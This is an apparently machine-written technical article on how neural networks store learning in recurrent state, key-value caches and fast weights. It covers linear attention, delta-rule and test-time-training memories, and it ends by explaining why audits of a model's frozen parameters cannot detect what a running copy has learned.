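# Learning stored in activations and fast weights, and why inspecting a model's parameters misses it

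## Where a neural network can keep what it learns

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers over many examples. The developer normally freezes them when training ends, and every user then runs the same fixed copy. The network can still learn in use after training has ended, which is called lifetime learning. As it runs, it computes with many numbers that are not parameters, and some of these carry over from one step to the next. They can accumulate information from the input and change how the network handles later input. An inspection of the parameters covers only what training left behind, so it misses lifetime learning, which is stored in these other numbers.

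### The kinds of storage

Slow weights are the parameters learned in training. In a language model with 27 billion parameters, they take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its input as it runs. Most last for a single step, and only those that last longer matter for learning. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) compare what three architectures keep from one step to the next.

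A conventional recurrent network keeps a vector called its recurrent state. At each step, it computes the new state by multiplying the old state by one matrix and the new input by another, adding the results, and squashing the sum into a limited range. The matrices don't change after training, so the state is the network's only memory of what has happened since it started running.

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a key-value cache. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every attention layer computes a "key" vector and a "value" vector and adds both to the cache. Later tokens compare their own "query" vectors with all the stored keys and take an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches. Old entries are not changed, so the cache grows with the text. *Minima-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing such caches, reports that the language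 model Qwen3.6-27B needs 65,536 bytes per token, since it stores one key and one value for each of 4 heads in 16 attention layers, with 256 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. A text of 128K tokens then needs 8 GiB. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 327 KB for the older Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for the older LLaMA-3.1 405B.

Fast weights are a matrix, or a small network, that the input rewrites while the model runs. The trained parameters, called slow weights, turn each input into a change to this matrix, and later inputs pass through the changed version. Fast weights are therefore a form of recurrent state, although the network uses them as weights. The file of trained parameters does not contain them, and in standard designs the matrix starts each sequence at zero. Qwen3.6-27B uses both activations and fast weights as memory. Three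 out of every four of its layers are Gated DeltaNet, a fast-weight type whose state stays the same size however long the text becomes.

Finally, the software around a model can save notes, extracted facts or whole transcripts in a database and paste the relevant ones into the model's input later. This external text memory is what most people mean by the "memory" of an AI assistant. It takes far less space than saving the key-value cache, the model's own working form of the text, for every session, as Kfir and Kfir (2026) propose for a personal assistant in *KV-LTM*. They estimate that at 30,000 tokens a day, a year of raw text would take about 49 MB, while the caches for most of the models they consider would take between 0.34 and 3.6 TB, some 7,000 to 73,000 times as much. They calculated these figures and have not yet measured a working system. The difference in size doesn't mean that a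 cache holds correspondingly more information, because the same model can compute it again from the same text. Kfir and Kfir argue that under ideal arithmetic, restoring a cache gives exactly the same result as reading the text afresh.

| Store | How quickly it changes | Size | Outlasts a session? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow weights | Only during training | Fixed; about 54 GB for 27 billion parameters | Yes | Not directly |
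| Activations within one step | At every step | Small beside the weights | No | Not directly |
| Recurrent state (vector) | At every step, by overwriting | Fixed | Only if the operator saves it | Not directly |
| Fast weights | At every step or every few steps | Fixed; one matrix per head and layer in common designs | Only if the operator saves them | Not directly |
| Key-value cache | One new entry per token | Grows; 65,536 bytes per token in Qwen3.6-27B | Only if the operator saves it | Not directly, but the source text may survive |
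| External text memory | Whenever the software writes to it | Grows; four or five bytes per token | Yes | Yes |

The fourth column depends more on the operator than on the network. A recurrent state or a cache is an array of numbers, so software can save it to disk at the end of a session and load it the next day. Kfir and Kfir describe saving and reusing caches as established engineering. The fresh start that users expect from a new conversation is therefore a deployment convention that an operator can drop without changing any parameters.

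### Two loops

A system learns when it has a procedure that turns experience into better performance. Storing information is not enough. In meta-learning, or "learning to learn", training produces this procedure using two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the slow weights over many tasks. The inner loop runs within a single task, or "lifetime", and learns by updating the state.

In a typical set-up, the training program draws a task at random and clears the network's state. The network then works on the task for an episode with its slow weights held fixed, receiving observations and some feedback on its performance. At the end, the program scores the episode, adjusts the slow weights in the direction that would have raised the score, and draws another task. Because the right answers differ from one task to the next, training can improve the score by storing a method for finding them in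 the slow weights, but not by storing the answers there. The network then has to keep the answers it finds in its state.

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that the inner algorithm runs in the network's activations, can continue when the weights are frozen, and may have very different properties from the algorithm that trained the network. In that work the outer loop was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it collects.

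The inner loop can store its results in a network's connections instead of in a vector. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) divides meta-learning systems into those that store what they learn in the changing activity of a recurrent network and those that store it in the connections, using a rule that changes them. *AutoHebb* (2026) is a recent example of the second kind. Its networks have both fixed and "plastic" weights. At the start of each episode, the fixed weights are frozen and the plastic weights are zero. During the episode, a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, updates the plastic weights under the control of a further signal. The outer loop changes the fixed weights only after the episode ends.

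A network whose weights do not change can correct itself only if its input includes feedback on its errors, such as the right answer to the previous question. Irie and Gershman point out that ordinary language-model training already has this form, because each new token is what the model should have predicted one step earlier. They therefore find it unsurprising that language models show in-context learning, which is learning from the input without changing the slow weights.

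### Early history

Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that normally change weights. They concluded that "a system which exhibits learning behavior may exhibit no synaptic weight modifications". To demonstrate this, they converted a network trained by backpropagation, the standard method of computing weight changes from errors, into one with fixed weights.

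*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) sketches how to convert a single connection's changeable weight into an activation. The connection starts with a rule that computes its new weight from the old weight, the input, the output and the error. Because the rule is a function, a second network can approximate it. A signal circulating in a loop stores the weight, and a unit that multiplies this signal by the input replaces the original connection. *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) turned this into a general design method, in which the weights store the learning algorithm and the loops store the acquired knowledge.

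Jürgen Schmidhuber let one network change the weights of another. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), a slow network learns by gradient descent (small repeated steps that reduce the error) to output weight changes for a fast network, which serves as short-term memory. In one experiment, a car owner parks in one of three slots and must recall where the car is after an unpredictable delay. The fast network had a single input unit, labelled WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?, and three output units for the slots. After fewer than 6,000 time steps of training, the slow network had learned to store the car's location by strengthening the connection from the input unit to the correct slot and leaving it in place until the car moved. A follow-up, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, emphasized that this saves storage, because a single weight can hold what would otherwise take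 up a whole unit. Others had proposed fast-changing connections in the 1980s, but Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, credit the 1991 work as the first in which a network learned by gradient descent to compute the changes.

Cotter and Conwell had shown that fixed-weight learners exist. In 2001, *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, showed that ordinary training can find one. In the simplest case, described in a companion paper by Younger and colleagues, the tasks were the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. The network received 256 examples of one function, then 256 of another chosen at random, and so on. Each example came with the correct answer to the previous one. Of the recurrent designs they tried, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has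 cells for holding a value over many steps, succeeded fully. With six memory cells and six ordinary neurons, it learned each new function in about ten examples, and a larger version learned quadratic functions in about 35. Learning in such a network lies entirely in its dynamics and continues when the weights are held constant, as *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) later noted.

The 2001 researchers thought it very difficult to extract the rules encoded in a recurrent network's weights, but when they examined the memory cells, they found that four of them held a binary code that numbered the sixteen functions. On a family of functions with three adjustable parameters, the cells held three continuous values. In this small case, the state was easier to decipher than the weights, although it helped that the experimenters had chosen the tasks and knew what there was to find.

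### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

In all of these experiments, a person decided where the learning would be kept, even when training discovered the method. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes leaving much more of the design to an AI-generating algorithm, a search process that would produce general AI by itself, as Darwinian evolution produced human intelligence. Its "three pillars" are searching for network architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and automatically generating the environments in which systems learn.

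Clune discusses storage under the pillar concerned with learning algorithms, which covers two families of work. In the first, which MAML made famous, the inner loop is an algorithm that people wrote, such as gradient descent, and the outer loop only finds starting weights from which it works quickly. In the second, the outer loop trains a recurrent network, and the learning algorithm forms within the network's activations. This could be any algorithm, since a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation. Clune also discusses what "materials" to build the learner from. In standard recurrent networks, only the activations change within a lifetime, but materials such as differentiable plasticity, which gives each connection a fixed part and a changing part, let the connections change as well. Clune expects that search will eventually choose the materials too.

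If so, nobody will have written down what the system stores, how it encodes it, or which parts hold it. An engineer could still list the places where information might be stored, because the software has to allocate memory for every number that persists, but there would be no account of what the numbers mean. Clune concedes that the approach would probably yield "a very large black box", and that makers understand a system better when they build it piece by piece. But he adds that present networks are already so hard to understand that the difference may not matter in the end.

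Automated search can produce readable storage. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) had a language model search for better memory systems for AI agents, and it produced 43 designs in 11 rounds. The search ran over Python code, and the researchers limited it to memories that return text to the agent's prompt, partly because such memories are easier to interpret. The best designs beat the hand-made ones the researchers tested. So the readability of the result depends a good deal on what the search's designers allow it to vary, and Clune's original proposal allows nearly everything.

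### Weight-level audits and behavioural tests

A weight-level audit is any examination of the slow weights alone. A checksum, which is a short code computed from a file, can confirm that the deployed weights are the approved ones. A comparison with a reference copy can show which parameters differ. In circuit analysis, researchers try to work out what computation a group of weights performs. None of these methods examines the recurrent state, cache or fast weights of a system that has been running for a while.

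Behavioural tests before release run the model, so they use its state and cache, and the inner loop can operate. But testers usually begin from an empty state or a short prompt, so they observe how the slow weights behave from that starting point.

A model's test results can depend heavily on what is in its context at the start. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 749 software-engineering tasks. With no earlier experience in its context, it solved 5.3% of them on an average attempt. With a record of its own earlier trials at the same task in context, the same weights solved 76.4%. These records typically ran to more than 80,000 tokens, and for the software tasks they seem to have included a successful trial, so part of the gain is probably recall of a known repair. A test from an empty context would still miss that gain.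 Gou and colleagues then trained the experience into the slow weights, and the altered model solved 51.4% with nothing in its context. Comparing its weights with the originals would detect this training, but not the learning behind the 76.4% result, which changed no weights.

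## The equivalence between linear attention and fast weights

A key-value cache grows with the text, while a fast-weight matrix stays the same size. Yet an attention layer without the softmax gives exactly the same outputs with either kind of memory. Schlag and colleagues emphasised this in 2021, and the fast-weight layers in current language models are refinements of this simplified attention.

### From a growing cache to one matrix

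An attention layer computes each token's query q, key k and value v by multiplying the token's vector by three matrices of slow weights. In the cache, the keys form the columns of a matrix K and the values those of a matrix V. The output is

y = V softmax(Kᵀq)

The product Kᵀq is a list of scores, one per stored token. Each score is the dot product of that token's key with the query, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying V by these weights gives a weighted average of the stored values.

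Without the softmax, only multiplications remain, and the order of grouping makes no difference to the result:

y = V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q

On the left, the layer compares the query with every stored key. On the right, it multiplies the values by the keys to get a single matrix, W = VKᵀ, and then applies W to the query. W has one row for each entry of a value and one column for each entry of a key, so its size does not depend on how many tokens the layer has read.

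VKᵀ is also a sum with one term per token. Each term is the outer product vkᵀ, a table in which every entry of v multiplies every entry of k. A new token therefore just adds a term:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜqₜ

Apart from small details, this is the fast-weight scheme that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Once the layer has added the outer product, it can discard the key and the value. Irie and Gershman therefore conclude that without the softmax, even a cache that grows forever is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size.

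Removing the softmax outright means that the attention weights may be negative and need not add up to 1. The linear transformer of 2020 avoids this. In softmax attention, the weight of a stored key is exp(k·q) divided by the sum of such terms over all stored keys. The linear transformer replaces exp(k·q) with φ(k)·φ(q), where the feature map φ is a function that turns a vector into one with only positive entries. The original choice of φ adds 1 to each positive entry and replaces any other entry x with eˣ. Because φ(k)·φ(q) is an ordinary dot product, the regrouping still works. The layer now keeps a matrix W and a vector z, called the normaliser:

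Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

yₜ = Wₜφ(qₜ) / (zₜ·φ(qₜ))

*Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) states that this exactly matches the attention form if W and z start at zero, the denominator is not zero, and the software does not add a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability. Many later models drop z. Schlag and colleagues found that z grows without limit on long texts, and instead scaled each key and query so that its entries add up to 1.

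Engineers use both forms of the calculation. In training, the whole text is available at once, so the software splits it into chunks. It uses the attention form within each chunk, because that form runs in parallel, and carries the matrix from one chunk to the next. When the model generates text, it uses the matrix form, which takes the same amount of computation for the millionth token as for the first. Irie and Gershman trace the underlying algebra to 1964, when Aizerman and colleagues related the perceptron, an early neural network, to methods that compare each new input with stored examples.

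### A worked example

Suppose each value is a single number, each key has two entries, and φ leaves its input unchanged. W is then a row of two numbers, which starts at (0, 0).

Storing 3 under the key (1, 0) adds 3 × (1, 0), so W becomes (3, 0). Storing 5 under the key (0, 1) makes it (3, 5). The query (1, 0) now returns 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, and the query (0, 1) returns 5. Both answers are exact because the keys are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero.

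The query (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with both keys and returns 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. This is larger than either stored value because the weights 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1.4. Dividing by the query's dot product with the normaliser, which is (1, 1) at this point, would give 5.8 / 1.4 ≈ 4.14, which is still a blend of 3 and 5. This mixing of stored values is called interference.

Now suppose the value for (1, 0) changes to 7. The additive rule turns (3, 5) into (10, 5), so the query (1, 0) returns 10, the sum of the old and new values, instead of 7. With the normaliser, now (2, 1), the query returns 5, the average of 3 and 7, which is also wrong.

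The delta rule first reads what the memory returns for the key, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Here βₜ is a step size, usually between 0 and 1. In the example, W initially returns 3, which is 4 below the new value, so a step size of 1 changes W from (3, 5) to (7, 5). The query (1, 0) then returns 7, and the query (0, 1) still returns 5. With a step size of 0.5, the query (1, 0) would return 5, halfway between the old and new values. As Zhang and colleagues note, a full overwrite needs a step size equal to 1 divided by the squared length of the key, which is 1 in this example.

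Keys that overlap still interfere with each other. Suppose W is (3, 5) and the delta rule stores 7 under the key (0.6, 0.8). W currently returns 5.8 for that key, which is 1.2 too low, so the rule changes W to (3.72, 5.96). The new key now returns exactly 7, but the old keys return 3.72 and 5.96 instead of 3 and 5.

### Capacity, and why the delta rule replaced addition

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Schlag and colleagues inferred from this that if the keys in linear attention have d entries after the feature map, a memory that only adds cannot hold more than d associations without retrieval errors. The number of tokens in a text soon exceeds d. A good memory then needs a way to select which associations to keep and which to replace, but pure addition cannot remove any.

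They tested the limit with random pairs of keys and values. The model read a sequence in which each key occurred once, then had to return the value for one of them. With 64-entry keys, plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Feature maps that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 entries delayed the errors until the number of pairs approached the number of entries. Softmax attention did better than all of them, although its training did not fully converge with more than 500 keys.

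A second experiment tested overwriting. The model read 40 pairs that used only 20 different keys, so many keys received a new value, and the right answer was always the latest one. The delta rule did best of the rules compared. The additive rule failed because it could not replace a value. The memory already had enough room for 20 keys, so a larger matrix would not have helped.

The delta rule also beat the additive rule on ordinary text. Schlag and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. In the larger of two configurations, the additive rule scored 33.0, the delta rule 31.5 and a standard transformer 29.6. They then carried the fast weights over from one stretch of text to the next without resetting them. The additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta model's fell to 29.4. Transformer-XL,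 a transformer that keeps a cache from earlier stretches of text, scored 65.5 when its cache was the same size as the delta model's matrix memory. With eight times the space it reached 30.1, still slightly worse than the delta model, and with 48 times the space it did better, at 25.5.

### Update rules as steps of online learning

Widrow and Hoff introduced the delta rule in 1960 to train networks, and it also trains the memory W inside a fast-weight layer. The squared error ½‖v − Wk‖² measures how far the memory's output for k is from v. Its gradient with respect to W is −(v − Wk)kᵀ, so a gradient descent step of size β is exactly the delta rule. Each token thus acts as one training example, with the key as the input and the value as the target.

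The additive rule is also a gradient step, but on a different quantity, −vᵀWk, which falls as the memory's output, Wk, aligns with v. This quantity has no minimum and keeps falling as W grows, which is why 3 and 7 added up to 10 in the example.

Such a memory can do more than return what it stored. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues, who chose the slow weights of an additive layer by hand so that the layer performs gradient descent on a regression problem. Each example's input serves as the key and its target as the value, apart from signs. Suppose the layer reads the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). It computes 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, and with a step size of 0.2 the stored number is 2. The query 3 then returns 6, although 3 was not among the examples. The layer has learned to double the input, and it stores this rule only in W.

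What the memory learns also depends on how the layer pairs keys with values. Standard layers pair the key and value of the same token. Zhang and colleagues instead store each value under the preceding token's key, so that the memory learns to predict what comes next.

The delta rule corrects one association at a time, and has no way of clearing out stale material in general. Mamba-2, a widely used state-space model, does this by multiplying the whole matrix by a number α between 0 and 1 before each write. If α stays at 0.99, a value written 100 tokens ago has faded to 37% of its strength. In the language of training this is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Gated DeltaNet, the type that fills three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.6-27B, combines decay with the delta rule:

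Wₜ = αₜWₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜWₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

In the worked example, with α = 0.9 and β = 1, the memory (3, 5) first shrinks to (2.7, 4.5). Writing 7 under the key (1, 0) then changes it to (7, 4.5). The value stored under the updated key is exactly 7, and the value under the other key has fallen by a tenth. The slow weights compute new values of α and β from each token, so training determines when the layer forgets and how strongly it writes.

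The table below uses the common notation that Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) give for Gated DeltaNet and two of its successors in *Linear Attention Architectures*. W′ is the old memory after decay, D is a set of decay rates, one for each entry of the key, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

| Rule | Decay | New memory | As a step of online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | W′ = αW | W′ + vkᵀ | Weight decay, then a step that aligns the answer for k with v, without checking the present answer |
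| Gated DeltaNet | W′ = αW | W′ + β(v − W′k)kᵀ | Weight decay, then a gradient step of size β on the squared error |
| Kimi Delta Attention | W′ = WD | W′ + β(v − W′k)kᵀ | Weight decay at a separate rate for each key entry, then a gradient step of size β on the squared error |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | W′ = WD | W′ + (w⊙v − W′(b⊙k))kᵀ | Weight decay at a separate rate for each key entry, then a correction in which b controls erasing and w controls writing |

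In Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, a single number, β, sets both how much of the old value the layer erases and how much of the new value it writes. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) use a separate gate for each. The correction is then generally no longer the gradient of a squared error, but they show that it exactly minimises another local objective, which includes a penalty for moving away from the decayed memory.

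Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the rules in models with 1.3 billion parameters, the same training text and the same memory size. One test placed several similar facts in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asked for one of them. Mamba-2 answered 21.4% of the questions correctly, Gated DeltaNet 27.8%, Kimi Delta Attention 28.0% and Gated DeltaNet-2 37.8%. The ranking varied between tests. On recalling a long random identifier from a text of the same length, Gated DeltaNet scored 60.6% and Gated DeltaNet-2 31.8%. When they removed the read-and-correct step from Gated DeltaNet-2 but kept its gates, scores on three retrieval tests fell by 7 to 18 points, while ordinary text prediction worsened much less. Because the two versions had the same number of parameters, this is good evidence that the correction itself helps.

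Decay does not always help, however. Irie and Gershman mention unpublished work in which it hurt performance in some game environments, and they recommend trying the delta rule both with and without decay.

### Memories that are small networks

A matrix is the simplest network, with one layer and no nonlinear step, but the original fast-weight idea allowed the fast network to have any design. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) tested several designs, including a multi-layer network, a recurrent network and an LSTM. In language modelling, the fast LSTM did better than a plain matrix with the delta rule, with a perplexity of 33.8 against 35.2, but the multi-layer network did worse, at 36.8.

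Test-time training builds such memories by carrying out the online-learning view literally. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe the common form, in which a small network g takes the place of the matrix. For each token, the layer does the following:

1. It computes a key, a value and a query with the slow weights.
2. It runs the key through g and measures the squared error between the result and the value.
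3. It changes the weights of g by one gradient step that reduces this error.
4. It runs the query through the changed g and passes on the result as its output.

If g is a single matrix, this procedure is the delta rule. If the layer also computes every gradient at the starting weights instead of the current ones, the procedure becomes additive linear attention. So the matrix memories above are special cases of test-time training, although their formulas contain no explicit training step.

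Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a deeper network as the memory and add two features of ordinary training. They call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the input differs from what the memory would have predicted. A very surprising passage can be followed by tokens that matter but produce only small gradients. Titans therefore carries part of each update over to the next one, a technique known as momentum:

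Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ × gradient

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the weights of the memory network and S for the running update. The numbers η and θ depend on the current token, so the layer can drop the momentum when the subject changes. A decay term, as in Mamba-2, lets old material fade. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans works on contexts of more than 2 million tokens and finds hidden facts in them more accurately than the baselines. They did not publish code with the paper, and *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, reports that the missing code and several unspecified design choices made the results hard to reproduce.

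Tandon and colleagues dropped the keys and values from the memory's training. Their model, TTT-E2E, is a transformer whose attention covers only about the latest 8,000 tokens. As it reads, it keeps training part of itself on the usual language-modeling task, predicting the next token. After every batch of about 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on its prediction errors for that batch. The step changes only the multilayer perceptrons (the ordinary weights between the attention layers) in the last quarter of the network. Each of these perceptrons is paired with a second one that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before deployment. When the model generates text, it also trains on its own output each time that output fills a batch.

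E2E stands for "end-to-end", which refers partly to how Tandon and colleagues prepare the starting weights. For each training text, the outer loop runs the inner loop as it would run in use, updating the weights through the text, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce the average error along the way. Ordinary training instead finds weights that predict well without these updates. The outer loop requires gradients of gradients, because the starting weights affect later errors through every update in between. In a toy model with no attention, test-time updates from ordinary starting weights helped only slightly, but with starting weights from the outer loop, the model did almost as well as one with full attention.

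The fast weights of TTT-E2E start at trained values instead of zero, so the parameter file contains them, but only as they were before the first batch.

With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted book text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. Some of this advantage doesn't come from learning during use, since TTT-E2E is already ahead within the first 1,000 tokens, before it has made any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights only need to suit the text at hand, because updates will adapt them to later text, whereas fixed weights must suit every position. Keeping up with full attention over long texts does depend on the updates. A 24-layer model failed to keep up when it updated only one or three layers, but kept up when it updated six. The main drawback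 is that training took 3.4 times as long as for full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens.

In all these designs, the slow weights determine what the memory retains, even when the update rule stays the same. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, observe that next-token prediction does little to train a model to keep a fact it will need only much later. If a story says that someone moved a key from the pantry to the bedroom, the model should be able to answer "bedroom" thousands of tokens later. Kim and Kothari trained existing models on such delayed questions without changing their update rules. On a test of reasoning over long texts, a model whose memory is itself a network scored 31.1%, compared with 25.6% when trained on the stories alone. A DeltaNet model rose from 21.2% to 22.5%, a difference within the margin of error. They do not claim that the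 delay caused the improvement, since practice at answering questions may explain part of it.

### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalence is exact only for linearised attention. Softmax attention uses exp(k·q), which no feature map with finitely many entries reproduces exactly. Schlag and colleagues discuss a method that approximates it with random features, but the approximation becomes exact only as the number of features goes to infinity. No fast-weight matrix of fixed size can therefore give the same outputs as a standard transformer, which must keep its growing cache.

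The exponential also makes retrieval sharper. If the query to the earlier memory, which holds 3 under (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1), is made ten times as long, to (6, 8), softmax attention gives the two values weights of 0.12 and 0.88 and returns 4.76. Doubling the query's length would bring the result to 4.96, almost exactly the value under the better-matching key. Linear attention with the normaliser returns 4.14 however long the query is, because the length cancels out. A softmax layer can therefore learn to pick out a single entry among thousands, even when the keys overlap.

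Tandon and colleagues tested exact recall by hiding a pass-key in a text of 128,000 tokens and asking for it at the end. Full attention found it in 99% of cases, Gated DeltaNet in 7% and TTT-E2E in 6%. A model with only attention to the latest 8,000 tokens also scored 7%, close to the share of the text its window covered. The fast weights in Gated DeltaNet and TTT-E2E therefore seem to have added nothing to exact recall at this length, even though TTT-E2E predicted ordinary text so well. Fixed-size memories can do better on shorter texts. In tests by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, a Gated DeltaNet without any attention layers found a pass-key among 8,000 tokens in 97.6% of cases. Because fixed-size memories can fail at exact recall over long texts, many designers combine them with attention layers. Even in a hybrid model of 31.6 billion parameters with some full attention, replacing the Mamba-2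 rule with Gated DeltaNet-2 raised the average benchmark score by 2.5 points.

A model can also revise a growing cache after writing it. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, trained transformers that pause after each window of text, run over it again and revise the stored keys and values, with learned gates that set how much of each old entry to keep. With one extra pass, a model of 1.2 billion parameters predicted unfamiliar code as well as a model without pauses that had 2.1 times as much context. The cache still had one entry per token, but its entries no longer came only from the first reading.

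Calling the state "weights" or "activations" does not by itself make it harder or easier to read. An engineer can write the entries of W as one long vector, which makes the layer a recurrent network with a linear update and leaves its behavior unchanged. Compression, however, does make the state harder to read. The memory (10, 5) in the worked example could have come from storing 3 and then 7 under the first key, or from storing 10 once, and the matrix is the same in both cases. A cache would hold separate entries for 3 and 7. The example is also easy to read only because its keys are known and lie along the axes. In a trained model, the slow weights produce the keys, and looking up an association in W requires knowing its key. An engineer can recompute W from the slow weights and the full input, but not from the slow weights alone, which limits what an audit of the slow weights can find.

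### How large the memory is

The size of a model's matrix memory is layers × heads per layer × value entries per head × key entries per head, all of which are given in the model's description. Each layer has several heads, which are independent copies of the mechanism, each with its own matrix.

The larger delta-rule model of Schlag and colleagues has 16 layers with 8 heads each. Each layer splits its 256-entry vectors evenly among the heads, so each head's keys and values have 32 entries. The model therefore has 16 × 8 × 32 × 32 = 131,072 fast weights, which matches the reported 0.13 million. This is about 0.15% of the number of trained parameters, which is 89.9 million.

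Larger models have wider heads, and the size of each head's matrix grows with the square of the width. For example, a model with 36 layers, 32 heads per layer and a 128 by 128 matrix per head would hold 36 × 32 × 128 × 128 = 18,874,368 numbers in its matrices, which take up about 38 MB at two bytes each. With softmax attention, each head would store 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value of every token, so its cache would outgrow the matrix after 64 tokens. At 128K tokens (131,072), the cache would be 2,048 times as large as the matrix. By the argument of Schlag and colleagues, each of the 1,152 matrices could hold at most 128 associations without interference, if φ does not lengthen the keys.

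Test-time training allows much larger memories, because the fast weights can be ordinary network layers, which standard software can already split across several chips. In the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, 88 million parameters change during use, more than a tenth of the model. An earlier variant, which updated small networks in every layer, had 18 million such parameters and took twice as long to process a text.

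## What an audit of frozen weights can and cannot establish

Suppose an operator starts two copies of a model from the same parameter file and gives them to different clients. The first client mentions that a supplier has moved from Turin to Lyon, and the second doesn't. If the operator resets neither copy and both clients later ask where the supplier is, the copies can give different answers even though their parameters are still identical.

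Let θ stand for the slow weights, s for the state, x for the input and y for the output. Each step then has the form

sₜ = F(θ, sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = G(θ, sₜ, xₜ)

where the model's code defines the functions F and G. A weight-level audit works out something from θ alone. Since θ is the same for both copies, the audit must reach the same verdict on both, however thorough it is. Better circuit analysis would not help, because the copies do not differ in the thing it analyses.

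So far this is true of any program that keeps data. Nobody expects to find a company's customer records by reading the source code of its database. How much the argument matters for neural networks depends on what a state can do to a model's behaviour, and on how much a person who knows θ can infer about s. A weight-level audit can miss three separate things:

- what this copy has learned, meaning the content of its present state
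- which states it could reach, given the inputs it might still receive
- how it came to its present state, meaning which inputs it read, in what order and from whom

Knowing one of these does not settle the others. An engineer might read "Lyon" out of the state without knowing whether the client or a forged email supplied it. Neither the value nor its source shows what the copy will hold a week later.

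### Context as a change of weights

The mathematics of a transformer block does not support the clean division implied by the database comparison, in which the state only holds records and the weights determine how the model treats them. In each block, an attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a matrix W of slow weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that the context affects the block's output exactly as a certain change to W would.

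Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token when the model sees no context, and a + d its output when the context is there. With the context, the feed-forward network computes W(a + d). To get the same result without the context, W needs a change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + d)

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (a·a)

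If a is not zero, multiplying ΔW by a gives (Wd)(aᵀa) / (a·a), which equals Wd because aᵀa and a·a are the same number. So (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d), and everything later in the block receives the same numbers and produces the same output. ΔW has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here a. It is also the update the delta rule would make to W if the key were a, the target value were W(a + d) and the step size produced a full overwrite.

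For example, let W have rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and suppose the context changes the attention output from (1, 1) to (3, 1). With the context, the network computes W(3, 1) = (3, 7). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the changed matrix has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). Multiplying it by the context-free output (1, 1) also gives (3, 7).

This ΔW is specific to one token. Suppose that for the next token the same context moves the attention output from (1, −1) to (1, 0). The right result is now W(1, 0) = (1, 2), but the matrix that worked for the previous token turns (1, −1) into (1, 1). The context therefore does not act as a single patch that the model writes once and reuses for every later token. Dherin and colleagues tried to approximate such a patch by fitting a single matrix to the changes for up to 100 query tokens. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression,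 fitting the matrix to more tokens made it more accurate on new queries, but it remained an approximation.

Linear attention does have a lasting object, the fast-weight matrix, which is the sum of the outer products vkᵀ from the context. Multiplying this matrix by the current query gives d. The matrix is the same for every query, but the equivalent change to W varies from token to token.

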